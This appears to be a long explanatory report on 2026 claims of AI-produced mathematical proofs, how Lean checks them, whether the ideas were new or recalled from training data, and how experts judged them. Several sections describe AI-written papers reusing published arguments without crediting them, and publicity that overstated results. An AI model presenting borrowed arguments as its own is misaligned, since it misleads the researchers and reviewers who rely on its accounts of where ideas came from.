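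*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts ten prompts, one for each of those summaries. It also reviews the claims and finds that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) fully solved and claims special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so the rest can't be checked by testing a single object, as the Jacobian counterexample can.

OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians advised on how to release the results. Engadget wrongly describes the group as having confirmed them. According to Mediafax, the group said that taking part did not amount to validating anything.

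#### How much of the release has Lean proofs?

Published figures range from under a quarter to nearly a half, mostly because they count different things. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives the lowest figure, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives the same figure as Leech and colleagues. In its announcement, OpenAI gives no figure but promises to keep adding Lean proofs to its repository.

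| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 6 October | "many" | proofs |
| Actu Alt Plus, 8 October | 162 of 722 (22%) | manuscripts, as reported |
| Leech and colleagues, 10 October | 42% of 372 (about 156) | problems with a complete Lean proof |
| Techno-Science, October | about 42% | main results |
| Quanta Magazine, 11 November | about a third | results |
| Xena, 12 November | about 45% of 722 (about 325) | papers with at least some Lean code |

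The figure of 162 probably counts families rather than manuscripts. It is 44% of the 372 families, close to the 42% in two other sources, but only 22% of the manuscripts, which matches none of the other sources. So about two in five families probably had a Lean proof of their main result in early October. Buzzard's 45% is a looser measure because it includes papers with incomplete code.

His post also counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript, for example, contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the remaining Lean statements with the papers. Buzzard has no particular reason to expect mismatches, but until somebody makes the comparison,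 "checked in Lean" doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked.

#### Withdrawals and repairs

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. It also revised 14 others to fix arguments or clarify their conditions. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof.

Seventeen corrections among 722 papers is a low rate, and Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics. But the number is hard to interpret because few people have probably read most of the papers closely. An error in one paper can also invalidate others that rely on it. One 62-page manuscript claims to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole numbers. The new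 proof depends on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

#### Zeros of the zeta function

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood ones, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann Hypothesis is that it is always exactly 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width inside that range. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, because they are symmetrical, below 1/8. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24 that is about 10^21, while the Riemann Hypothesis would give about 10^12. Lean accepts the proof, and at least one outsider has repeated the check. The Lean statement is only nine lines and uses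 the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's library of standard mathematics, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch with the paper's theorem.

#### Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4

Another manuscript claims a faster way to multiply very large matrices. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, Strassen's method needs about *n*^2.81 operations, and later methods had brought the exponent down to roughly 2.37. It can't go below 2, since the answer alone has *n*² entries. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release's results in computer science and related fields, lists OpenAI's claimed proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, but the listing doesn't establish that the proof is correct. Under the new bound, doubling *n* would multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with about 5.2 under the earlier record. Even a correct proof wouldn't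 necessarily speed up any real computer, because methods with the best exponents tend to be faster only for matrices larger than anyone will ever use.

### Three claims from late October

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One proves the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had previously proved it only up to dimension three. The conjecture is the counterpart in ordinary space of the finite Kakeya problem that AlphaEvolve worked on.

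Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem with *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. The task is to determine whether some combination of choices satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, and the best known methods take roughly 1.3^n steps. The hypothesis is that there is some number *b* greater than 1 such that no method can beat b^n. A disproof means that for every such *b*, however close to 1, some method beats b^n. The time might still grow too fast for these methods to be usable, and whether P equals NP would remain open. OpenAI released the model's output on this result and on Kakeya so that experts could start to examine it.

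A related problem, VP versus VNP, is the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. It is the question of whether the permanent is fundamentally harder to compute than the determinant. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both are easy to compute at this size, but for large tables the determinant remains easy and the permanent seems not to. Proving that VP and VNP differ requires showing that the work needed to compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* table eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's August results include a lower bound of order n⁴/log n for one type of formula, and the October catalogue lists a cubic bound for expressing permanents as determinants. Neither bound exceeds every fixed power of *n*, so neither proves that VP ≠ VNP.

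The third announcement concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. The corresponding Millennium problem requires a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and a proof that its lightest particle has a mass above zero, the "mass gap". OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private at first because they wanted to be convinced it was correct.

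The committee released the Lean code in November, along with an assessment. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves the wrong thing. He says OpenAI shows that a sequence of approximations has a limit but doesn't establish enough about that limit's properties. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties. Woit is an angry critic of the whole announcement, but his objection doesn't depend on an error in the proof. Lean can confirm every step, but it can't determine whether the proof establishes existence in the sense the prize committee meant.

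### November: the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. He believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. If they had, their proof superseded the October result about zeros beyond 7/8.

In the account that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes a collaboration. He says he chose the approach, combining two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends on 16 November. He doesn't say which version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

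The argument adapts one that Sergei Stepanov used for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov built a function that is zero many times over at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes *m* times at each point, there can be at most *D*/*m* points. Mathematicians normally detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. According to Alpöge, Claude proposed using a very long chain of operations called theta lifts as a substitute, with each lift playing the role of one repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain has √*X* lifts.

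A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof. They had applied the four tests from Buzzard's post of the previous week:

1. **Is the statement right?** The proof uses the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same result.
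3. **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's core program, called the kernel, accepted it, and so did several checkers written by other people in other programming languages.

The last test matters because Lean has had bugs, including one earlier in the year that could have let it accept a false proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to occur in another. Two of the checkers have also been formally proved unable to accept an invalid argument.

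Sutherland, who had been sceptical of OpenAI's claims about its October results, published his own check. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules passed his check and that the five main theorems use only Lean's standard axioms. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the still broader versions that number theorists would like.

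This is stronger verification than almost any human proof has received, but hardly anyone understands the argument. Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long to check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him admitting that he hasn't mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. He expects people to simplify the proof massively, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft explanation.

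### Where the claims stood in December 2026

In this table, "not established" means that there is no adequate public confirmation. It doesn't mean that anyone has found an error.

| Claim | Who asserted it, and when | Does Lean accept a proof? | Does the Lean statement match the problem? | Do experts understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | OpenAI, May | experts could judge the written proof | does not arise | yes, and some have built on it |
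| Jacobian counterexample | July | a direct calculation is enough | does not arise | they can check the example easily |
| Ten results | OpenAI, August | yes, according to OpenAI | twelve statements are open to inspection | not established for the set |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, 8 September | yes | probably, in Hansen's view | partly; the paper and the code differ |
| October release as a whole | OpenAI, 6 October | about two families in five | not established for many; about 38 theorems lack the main statement | not established for most |
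| No zeta zeros beyond 7/8 | OpenAI, 6 October | yes | very probably | experts have begun to explain it |
| Matrix exponent 9/4 | OpenAI, 6 October | not established | not established | not established |
| Kakeya in all dimensions; Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI, 26 October | not established | not established | experts are studying the output |
| Yang–Mills existence | OpenAI, 26 October | the committee released code and a validation | Woit disputes that it answers the Millennium question | not established |
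| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude, 20 November | yes, with several checkers | yes | only in outline |

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so neither the Riemann proof nor the Navier–Stokes proof can win a prize before late 2028.

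## Were the answers already in the literature or the training data

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. Somebody may have published the same argument decades ago, and a language model may have read it. This matters for the criterion that a system should use methods absent from the human record. When a model solves a problem that people believed to be open, there are three possibilities:

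1. The answer was already in print, and the problem only looked open.
2. The key idea was in print, but for another problem.
3. Only the ingredients were in print, such as standard theorems and techniques, and nobody had combined them in this way.

An answer that was already published fails the criterion. An answer that borrows its key idea mostly fails too, although people do a good deal of mathematics by noticing that an old idea fits a new problem. A new combination of known ideas can meet the criterion only if it is more than routine.

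### Ten "solved" Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős left behind and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University saw Problem 339 on the site and thought it looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, and it pointed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems.

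eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the story grew. Sellke wrote, accurately, that the problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied, "This is embarrassing." The original post came down, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, as Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports.

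Sawhney and Sellke described the result more carefully in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), where they list the ten as problems whose published solutions they had located. At the end of that October, Bloom's site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Sawhney and Sellke point out that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems others had already solved, because Erdős had scattered his questions over so many places. So people also rediscover old results without knowing it. The episode is good evidence that language models can search the literature but no evidence of new methods.

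### What Gemini found in 700 open problems

A few months later, in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) systematically tried Google's model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. A language model then narrowed down the answers, and human experts graded 200 of them for correctness and novelty.

| What the experts found | Answers |
|---|---|
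| The argument was flawed | 137 |
| The argument worked, but the model had misread the problem | 50 |
| The answer was correct and addressed the intended problem | 13 |

An answer to a misread problem can be correct but worthless. For example, if a question leaves out a condition that mathematicians take for granted, a model may need only a couple of lines to answer it as written.

The paper's abstract classifies five of the 13 correct answers as seemingly new and eight as already in the literature. The main text instead lists four as new, four that Gemini worked out but that turned out to match earlier publications, and five for which Gemini found the published solution. On either count, at most 2.5% of the graded answers were new.

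The number of new solutions had already fallen once by then, because Feng and colleagues reclassified the solution to Problem 935 as a rediscovery a week after releasing the first version. They regard their count as an upper bound, since more old papers may turn up. They suggest that these problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". The solution to Problem 1089, for instance, was an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper whose author didn't know it answered a question of Erdős's.

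The figure of 13 out of 700 isn't a hit rate for research, because most of the 13 weren't new and the automatic check may have discarded correct answers that no expert saw.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397 was a question from China's 2012 olympiad team selection test. Problem 728 had been open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods.

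Terence Tao started a public wiki that tracks such cases. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts its entries up to 30 June 2026. For 57 problems, an AI worked independently and nobody has found earlier work. For 24, somebody found relevant literature afterwards, and for 37 the AI knowingly built on existing papers. If the first two groups don't overlap, people have so far found relevant literature for about three in ten of the results that first looked independent.

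The wiki doesn't record every failed attempt. To avoid that bias, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) fixed a list of 68 open problems in advance. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, and four other models solved none.

### The missing citations of August 2026

When OpenAI published the ten results in August 2026, it claimed in its announcement that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". But in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians object that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them.

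One of the two is the new sphere-packing bound. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI presents the argument as its own in its paper. He accuses the company of research misconduct.

The other is the construction of a non-sofic group. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some of his colleagues found that the key step combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in their paper, but he criticized the company's publicity for leaving them out.

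OpenAI changed the claim about a decade without progress. A spokesperson said the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians, and that it would make small updates to the paper.

Neither complaint denies that OpenAI's theorems are new. If Miller is right, the key idea applied in the sphere-packing result had already been published. The non-sofic group is harder to classify because the step that made it work was a combination nobody had tried, or at least published. Both complaints are about missing credit, but Miller's therefore weakens the claim of a new method more.

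The unit distance proof has a similar problem. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood says she and others recognised "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited". She would call it malpractice if a person had known those ideas and not credited them.

It is hard to say what "known" means for a language model. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly for every document, but keeps no record of which documents influenced which idea. Asking the model for its sources may help, but it can't reliably establish where an argument came from.

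### Why absence is so hard to prove

Failed searches can't prove that an idea is new, because someone may still find an older paper that contains it. The number of results counted as new in any batch can therefore only fall as people read more.

An idea can also be missing from the human record but present in a model's training data, or the reverse. If a model rediscovers a theorem it never read, the theorem isn't new, but rediscovering it is still impressive. If it repeats an argument from an obscure web page, experts may mistake the argument for a new one. And a model that has read a solution may still work it out afresh, producing the same proof it would have produced from memory.

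The developers of the strongest models don't disclose their full training data, so outsiders can't search it. Even if they could, a search for matching words would miss a proof written in another language or notation, or a result that appears only as a special case of a more general theorem.

Some mathematical ideas never reach a journal and spread through talks and conversations instead. Mathematicians call results that specialists know but nobody has written up "folklore". A model may have picked up traces of these from lecture notes or forum posts, while an expert who checks the journals finds nothing. Researchers also worry that unpublished work they do with an AI lab's tools could reach its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises this question about the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI disputes one participant's account, and according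 to TNW, the answer "depends on believing the lab".

AlphaZero learned without human games, so it could not have copied its moves from them. The same was true of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which rediscovered corner sequences that Go players had long used. Researchers could check whether its other moves were new to people by searching large databases of recorded Go games, but they can't look up a mathematical idea in the same way.

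### Problems without a public answer

An obvious precaution is to use problems whose answers have never been online, as First Proof does, but contributors can make mistakes. The Fields medalist Martin Hairer supplied a problem for the first round and overlooked a partial proof on his own website. Scientific American reports that somebody soon found a copy in an internet archive.

Using unpublished problems mostly rules out the possibility that a model remembered the answer. The model may still have borrowed the key idea from existing work, and the contributor's own proof may use the same method.

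Another approach is to ask models about discoveries too recent for them to know. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested this in 2025. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which models proposing research ideas could search only papers from before 1 January 2026. To check whether the models already knew about later work, the researchers gave five models the titles of ten later papers and asked what the papers contained. They found no reliable recall, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models had never seen any of the later papers.

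Such tests also go out of date, because the next generation of models may have been trained on the answers. The organisers have to keep checking the literature too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing models, moved four problems to its rediscovery set after people or machines solved them in 2026. It dropped another because the answer had been in the literature all along.

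Disguising a famous discovery doesn't work well either. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave an open model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) pairs of rival explanations and asked which one in each pair reinterpreted the evidence. Three pairs came from the history of science and two were made up. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names. When the researchers replaced every name and symbol, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing.

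Relativity was the exception, and the model got it right every time. Its formulas contain the factor

1 / √(1 − v²),

which is recognisable whatever letter stands for the speed *v*. This was one fairly small model and only 60 trials per condition, but the result suggests that a modern model can't take a fair exam on Einstein's most famous discovery. It would have to be a model that had never read about it.

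### The Einstein Test

The computer scientist David Harel and several colleagues have proposed a test on this principle, which they call the Einstein Test. It would go like this:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. Experts choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers in advance. They assemble the knowledge available before it and exclude everything later. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test.
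3. The testers explain the problem that scientists faced at the time. For special relativity, this could be the puzzling behaviour of light.
4. The system may ask for experiments. The experts supply the results if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them.
5. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. It fails if it gives up or insists on a wrong answer.

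Passing the test would be strong evidence that a system can go beyond the human record it learned from. People know the answer today, but it would not have been in that record.

The test has weaknesses, and its designers are aware of most of them. Keeping out later knowledge would be very difficult. A description of the problem can reveal which facts turned out to matter, and the system can infer from being tested that a solution exists, which Einstein didn't know. It is also unclear how many breakthroughs a system should have to reproduce. Harel and his colleagues left such details open and proposed the test without running it. They also suggested a later version in which a system gets all current knowledge and must produce a breakthrough nobody has made yet.

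### Models that have read only old books

Several groups have trained models of the kind the Einstein Test needs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's output describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

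Michael Hla has built two smaller models, GPT-1900 and GPT-1905. GPT-1905 trained on about 40 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), including Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but nothing on special relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, mostly from books in Harvard's library.

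Luo and colleagues give the most detailed account of how later text leaks into a collection of old text. Libraries stamp and catalogue old books, and scanning adds web addresses, so the researchers wrote rules to remove these traces. They also built the model's vocabulary of word pieces from the old text alone. Some later text still got through because the collection dates a journal by the year it first appeared, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in volumes from decades later. The researchers traced the model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to this error. It is a particular problem for the Einstein Test because articles on relativity are likely to be in long-running scientific journals.

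Teaching the model to answer questions can also introduce modern knowledge, because developers usually use examples written by people or current models. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if its words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions to go with these answers, and people checked them for anachronisms. The researchers then trained a copy of the historical model to write questions, which produced almost 288,000 more examples.

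To measure leakage, they asked each model about 1,744 historical events. An answer counted if it gave the right year and a true fact that wasn't in the question. The table's recall figures are for versions trained to answer questions, while the science scores are for the base models. Guessing would score about 25% on the science questions. Qwen3-4B is an ordinary modern model, included for comparison.

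| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Events before the cut-off recalled | Events after the cut-off recalled | Easy school science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 0.0% | 55.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 0.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | not tested | not tested | 77.4% |

The leakage looks tiny, but these models also can't recall most of their training text. TypewriterLM recalls about one in sixteen events from before its cut-off. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its training text could cover one or two in every hundred later events. Talkie has some leakage too, since it could correctly name who was American president in 1936.

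None of this work ran the Einstein Test. Luo and colleagues measured what their model remembers and how well it handles general tasks, not whether it can discover anything. Hla came closer with *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a version of his model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for reasoning about physics. But anyone designing such rewards today knows what physicists later discovered. Luo and colleagues also note that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models had written freely. If it proposed something like the photon, we couldn't be confident that the idea came from reading nineteenth-century physics.

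A failure would be no more informative, because a model that barely beats guessing on easy school science isn't going to discover relativity, even if language models in general could. Larger models need more text, and the supply of text from before 1905 is fixed. Training on problems with an automatic checker could help, because marking an answer right or wrong reveals little about later science. But someone would still have to choose problems that don't hint at later discoveries.

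## Were the methods new in the judgment of experts

A search of the literature can't prove that an idea is new, so experts have to judge whether it is. The criterion about experts requires that they find a system's methods new and also learn from them. Go professionals did both with programs like AlphaZero. In 2026, mathematicians said a lot about AI, but more about how important the results were than about how the systems had reached them.

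### What could count as new

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combining means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploring means searching a space with fixed rules and finding something nobody had noticed. Transforming means changing the rules, so that people can have ideas that made no sense before. Mathematicians transformed algebra when they accepted a square root of −1.

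AlphaZero beat everyone at chess by exploring what the existing rules allowed, without changing any of them. A comparable leap in mathematics therefore doesn't have to transform the field either, although sceptics who want to see new paradigms are asking for that.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, suggests questions that are easier to apply. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* includes his commentary on a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, in which he urges readers to look at the methods as well as the score:

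1. Are the methods new, or do they combine existing ideas?
2. Do they help to solve other problems?
3. Do they change how people understand an area, or do they work only once?

Bloom pictures mathematical knowledge as a spiky shape, because specialists push outwards in separate directions and leave gaps between them. Mathematicians can fill a gap by combining known ideas, but they need a new technique to move the boundary outwards. In mid-2026 he thought AI had only filled gaps, though often in creative and unexpected ways.

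Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed two scales for labelling AI mathematics. One rates autonomy, from mainly human work through collaboration to essentially autonomous work, and the other rates significance, up to a landmark breakthrough. The scales are useful for checking headlines, but they don't separate a new method from a new result. The technique that settles a problem can be known or new, whether the problem is famous or obscure.

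### The Erdős problems

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto has criticised the hype around AI mathematics, so his changes of mind are informative. In January 2026, he put the models at about the level of a contest problem, according to Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In May, according to Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026), he called the solution of Erdős Problem 1196 "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier ones. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes him calling the later disproof of the unit distance conjecture the "unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far".

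Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve it. Specialists who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT left it in its original form, though Terence Tao thinks the solution implicitly connects numbers with probability. Jared Lichtman of Stanford compared the solution to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention".

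Among expert comments on AI mathematics, Lichtman's is perhaps the closest to what Go players said about Move 37. But he and Tao co-authored the paper on the solution, so they aren't entirely detached. Castelvecchi also found that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature.

The unit distance disproof got stronger praise. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes him and Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who called the construction "intimidating". OpenAI had asked for these comments, and in July Tsimerman announced that he was joining the company. Either could still be right, but Gowers was judging whether the paper was good enough for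 a top journal, and such journals also publish brilliant uses of known methods.

The unit distance proof combines existing ideas by applying the theory of number fields to a problem about points in the plane. Bloom, who raised the question of newness, also counts it as a use of existing ideas.

The answer to his question about other problems is clearly yes. People substantially improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to attack the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems. Adding any two of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, or one to itself, gives 7 different sums, and multiplying them gives 9 different products. For 1, 2, 4 and 8, there are 10 sums but only 7 products. Erdős expected that for large sets of *n* numbers, at least one of these counts would have to grow almost as fast as *n*². The four mathematicians found sets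 of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers.

This is good evidence that experts learned from the AI's proof, because they used the same kind of technique and not just its conclusion. Some of the credit belongs to the older theory behind the technique, which they could have learned from a textbook. But nobody had successfully applied that theory to such problems before May.

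Bloom partly answers his own question about understanding. He thinks people who study counting and arrangement now have deep results from class field theory, a part of algebraic number theory, among their tools. He also warns that the importance of a solution may take decades to become clear.

### Disagreement over the August proofs

Henry Yuen, who works on quantum information, could compare one of OpenAI's August results with his own research. In the games he studies, two players who can't talk to each other use shared quantum particles to help them answer a referee's questions. If they can't be sure of winning one round, their chance of winning *n* rounds at once should shrink as *n* grows. In 2016, Yuen proved that it shrinks at least as fast as an inverse power of *n*, but left open whether it shrinks exponentially. With 100 rounds, a chance of 1/*n* is 1%, while a chance of 0.9^*n*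 is about 0.003%.

OpenAI's model proved the exponential version. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that the proof starts where his paper left off and uses techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know. The next step is what he calls a "leap of intuition". He presumed the proof was correct but didn't understand why anyone would have thought of this approach, and he asked to hear from experts who found the calculations familiar. So Yuen, who knew the problem best, couldn't immediately say whether the main idea was new.

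Another August result concerns the permanent, a formula like the determinant but with only plus signs. The model proved that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table takes at least about *n*² log log *n* additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, picked this as the result that excited him most in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*.

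Two commenters on his blog were much less excited. One, Robert, called the proof an application of a method that Baur and Strassen published in the 1980s. That method gives a stronger bound, *N* log *N*, for some other formulas with *N* variables. The new bound is only about *N* log log *N*, where *N* = *n*² is the number of entries in the table. For a table with 1,000 rows and columns, using logarithms to base 2, the new bound is about 3 times the number of entries, and *N* log *N* is about 20 times. The other commenter agreed that the techniques were classical, but thought that finding a way to apply them to the permanent had taken real work.

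Aaronson replied that if the proof was so routine, it was strange that the bound for something as famous as the permanent had stayed at *n*² for decades. Robert answered that the best-known research programme on the permanent was about a different measure of difficulty. Neither claimed to have found an error. They disagreed about how much credit a system deserves for seeing that an old method would work.

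### The October release

Most of the reactions to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were about the results. In the table, Frank Calegari's quotation comes from the review by Leech and colleagues. The others come from Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*; Infobae's *'Impresionante', 'devastador': OpenAI ha trastocado el mundo de las matemáticas* (2026); Qubit's *„A matematika történetének legjelentősebb pillanata* (2026); and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi.

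| Mathematician | What they judged | Verdict | Result or method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Kontorovich | no zeta zeros beyond 7/8 | an "instant Fields Medal" if a human had done it | result |
| Ken Ono | the same | it will have an encyclopedia of consequences | result |
| Frank Calegari | the same | nobody imagined proving it without the full Riemann Hypothesis | result, and indirectly method |
| Steven Strogatz | matrix exponent 9/4 | like Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by 55 cm | result |
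| Martin Bridson | the whole release | until recently, such progress in a day was impossible to imagine | result |
| Alvaro Lozano-Robledo | the whole release | why publish hundreds of unchecked solutions at once? | neither |
| Peter Woit | the whole release | a "slopocalypse" | neither |

Calegari's verdict is the most informative about method, because it means experts had seen no way to reach this result on its own. Strogatz's verdict depends on a proof that nobody had publicly confirmed. Ono also helped found a company that builds AI for mathematics.

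Aaronson wrote about the release in "The Mathocalypse", a post that Mowshowitz quotes. One of the manuscripts contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Aaronson expected some people to dismiss the solved problems as "glorified contest puzzles". The Unique Games Conjecture makes that dismissal hard to accept, but an important problem can still be solved with a known method.

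Many other mathematicians contributed to a compilation called "100+ reactions to 100+ solutions". According to Planet Musings, they mostly aren't writing about an AI apocalypse.

### The quasi-Riemann result

The result about zeros beyond 7/8, which mathematicians call the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is harder to assess with Bloom's questions than the unit distance proof. Leech and colleagues list its originality as "nothing much", but with a question mark. The quasi-Riemann paper contains a new sieve, a technique for picking out primes by removing multiples of smaller numbers, but its stated main contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

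OpenAI also released a weaker version, with 11/12 in place of 7/8, which the mathematician Alexander Dunn believed was correct. According to Norton, in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, the proof of this version draws on techniques that Dunn had developed with Maksym Radziwiłł. This is compatible with Calegari's surprise, since experts may know most of the tools in a proof without ever having imagined that they could achieve so much.

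By 10 October, one follow-up paper had appeared outside the release, and four other papers in the release cited the result. This is weaker evidence than the sum-product paper, because citations show that a result is useful but not that anyone has learned its method. For example, an algorithm designer needs only the statement of the theorem to get a fast way to take square roots modulo a prime without making random choices.

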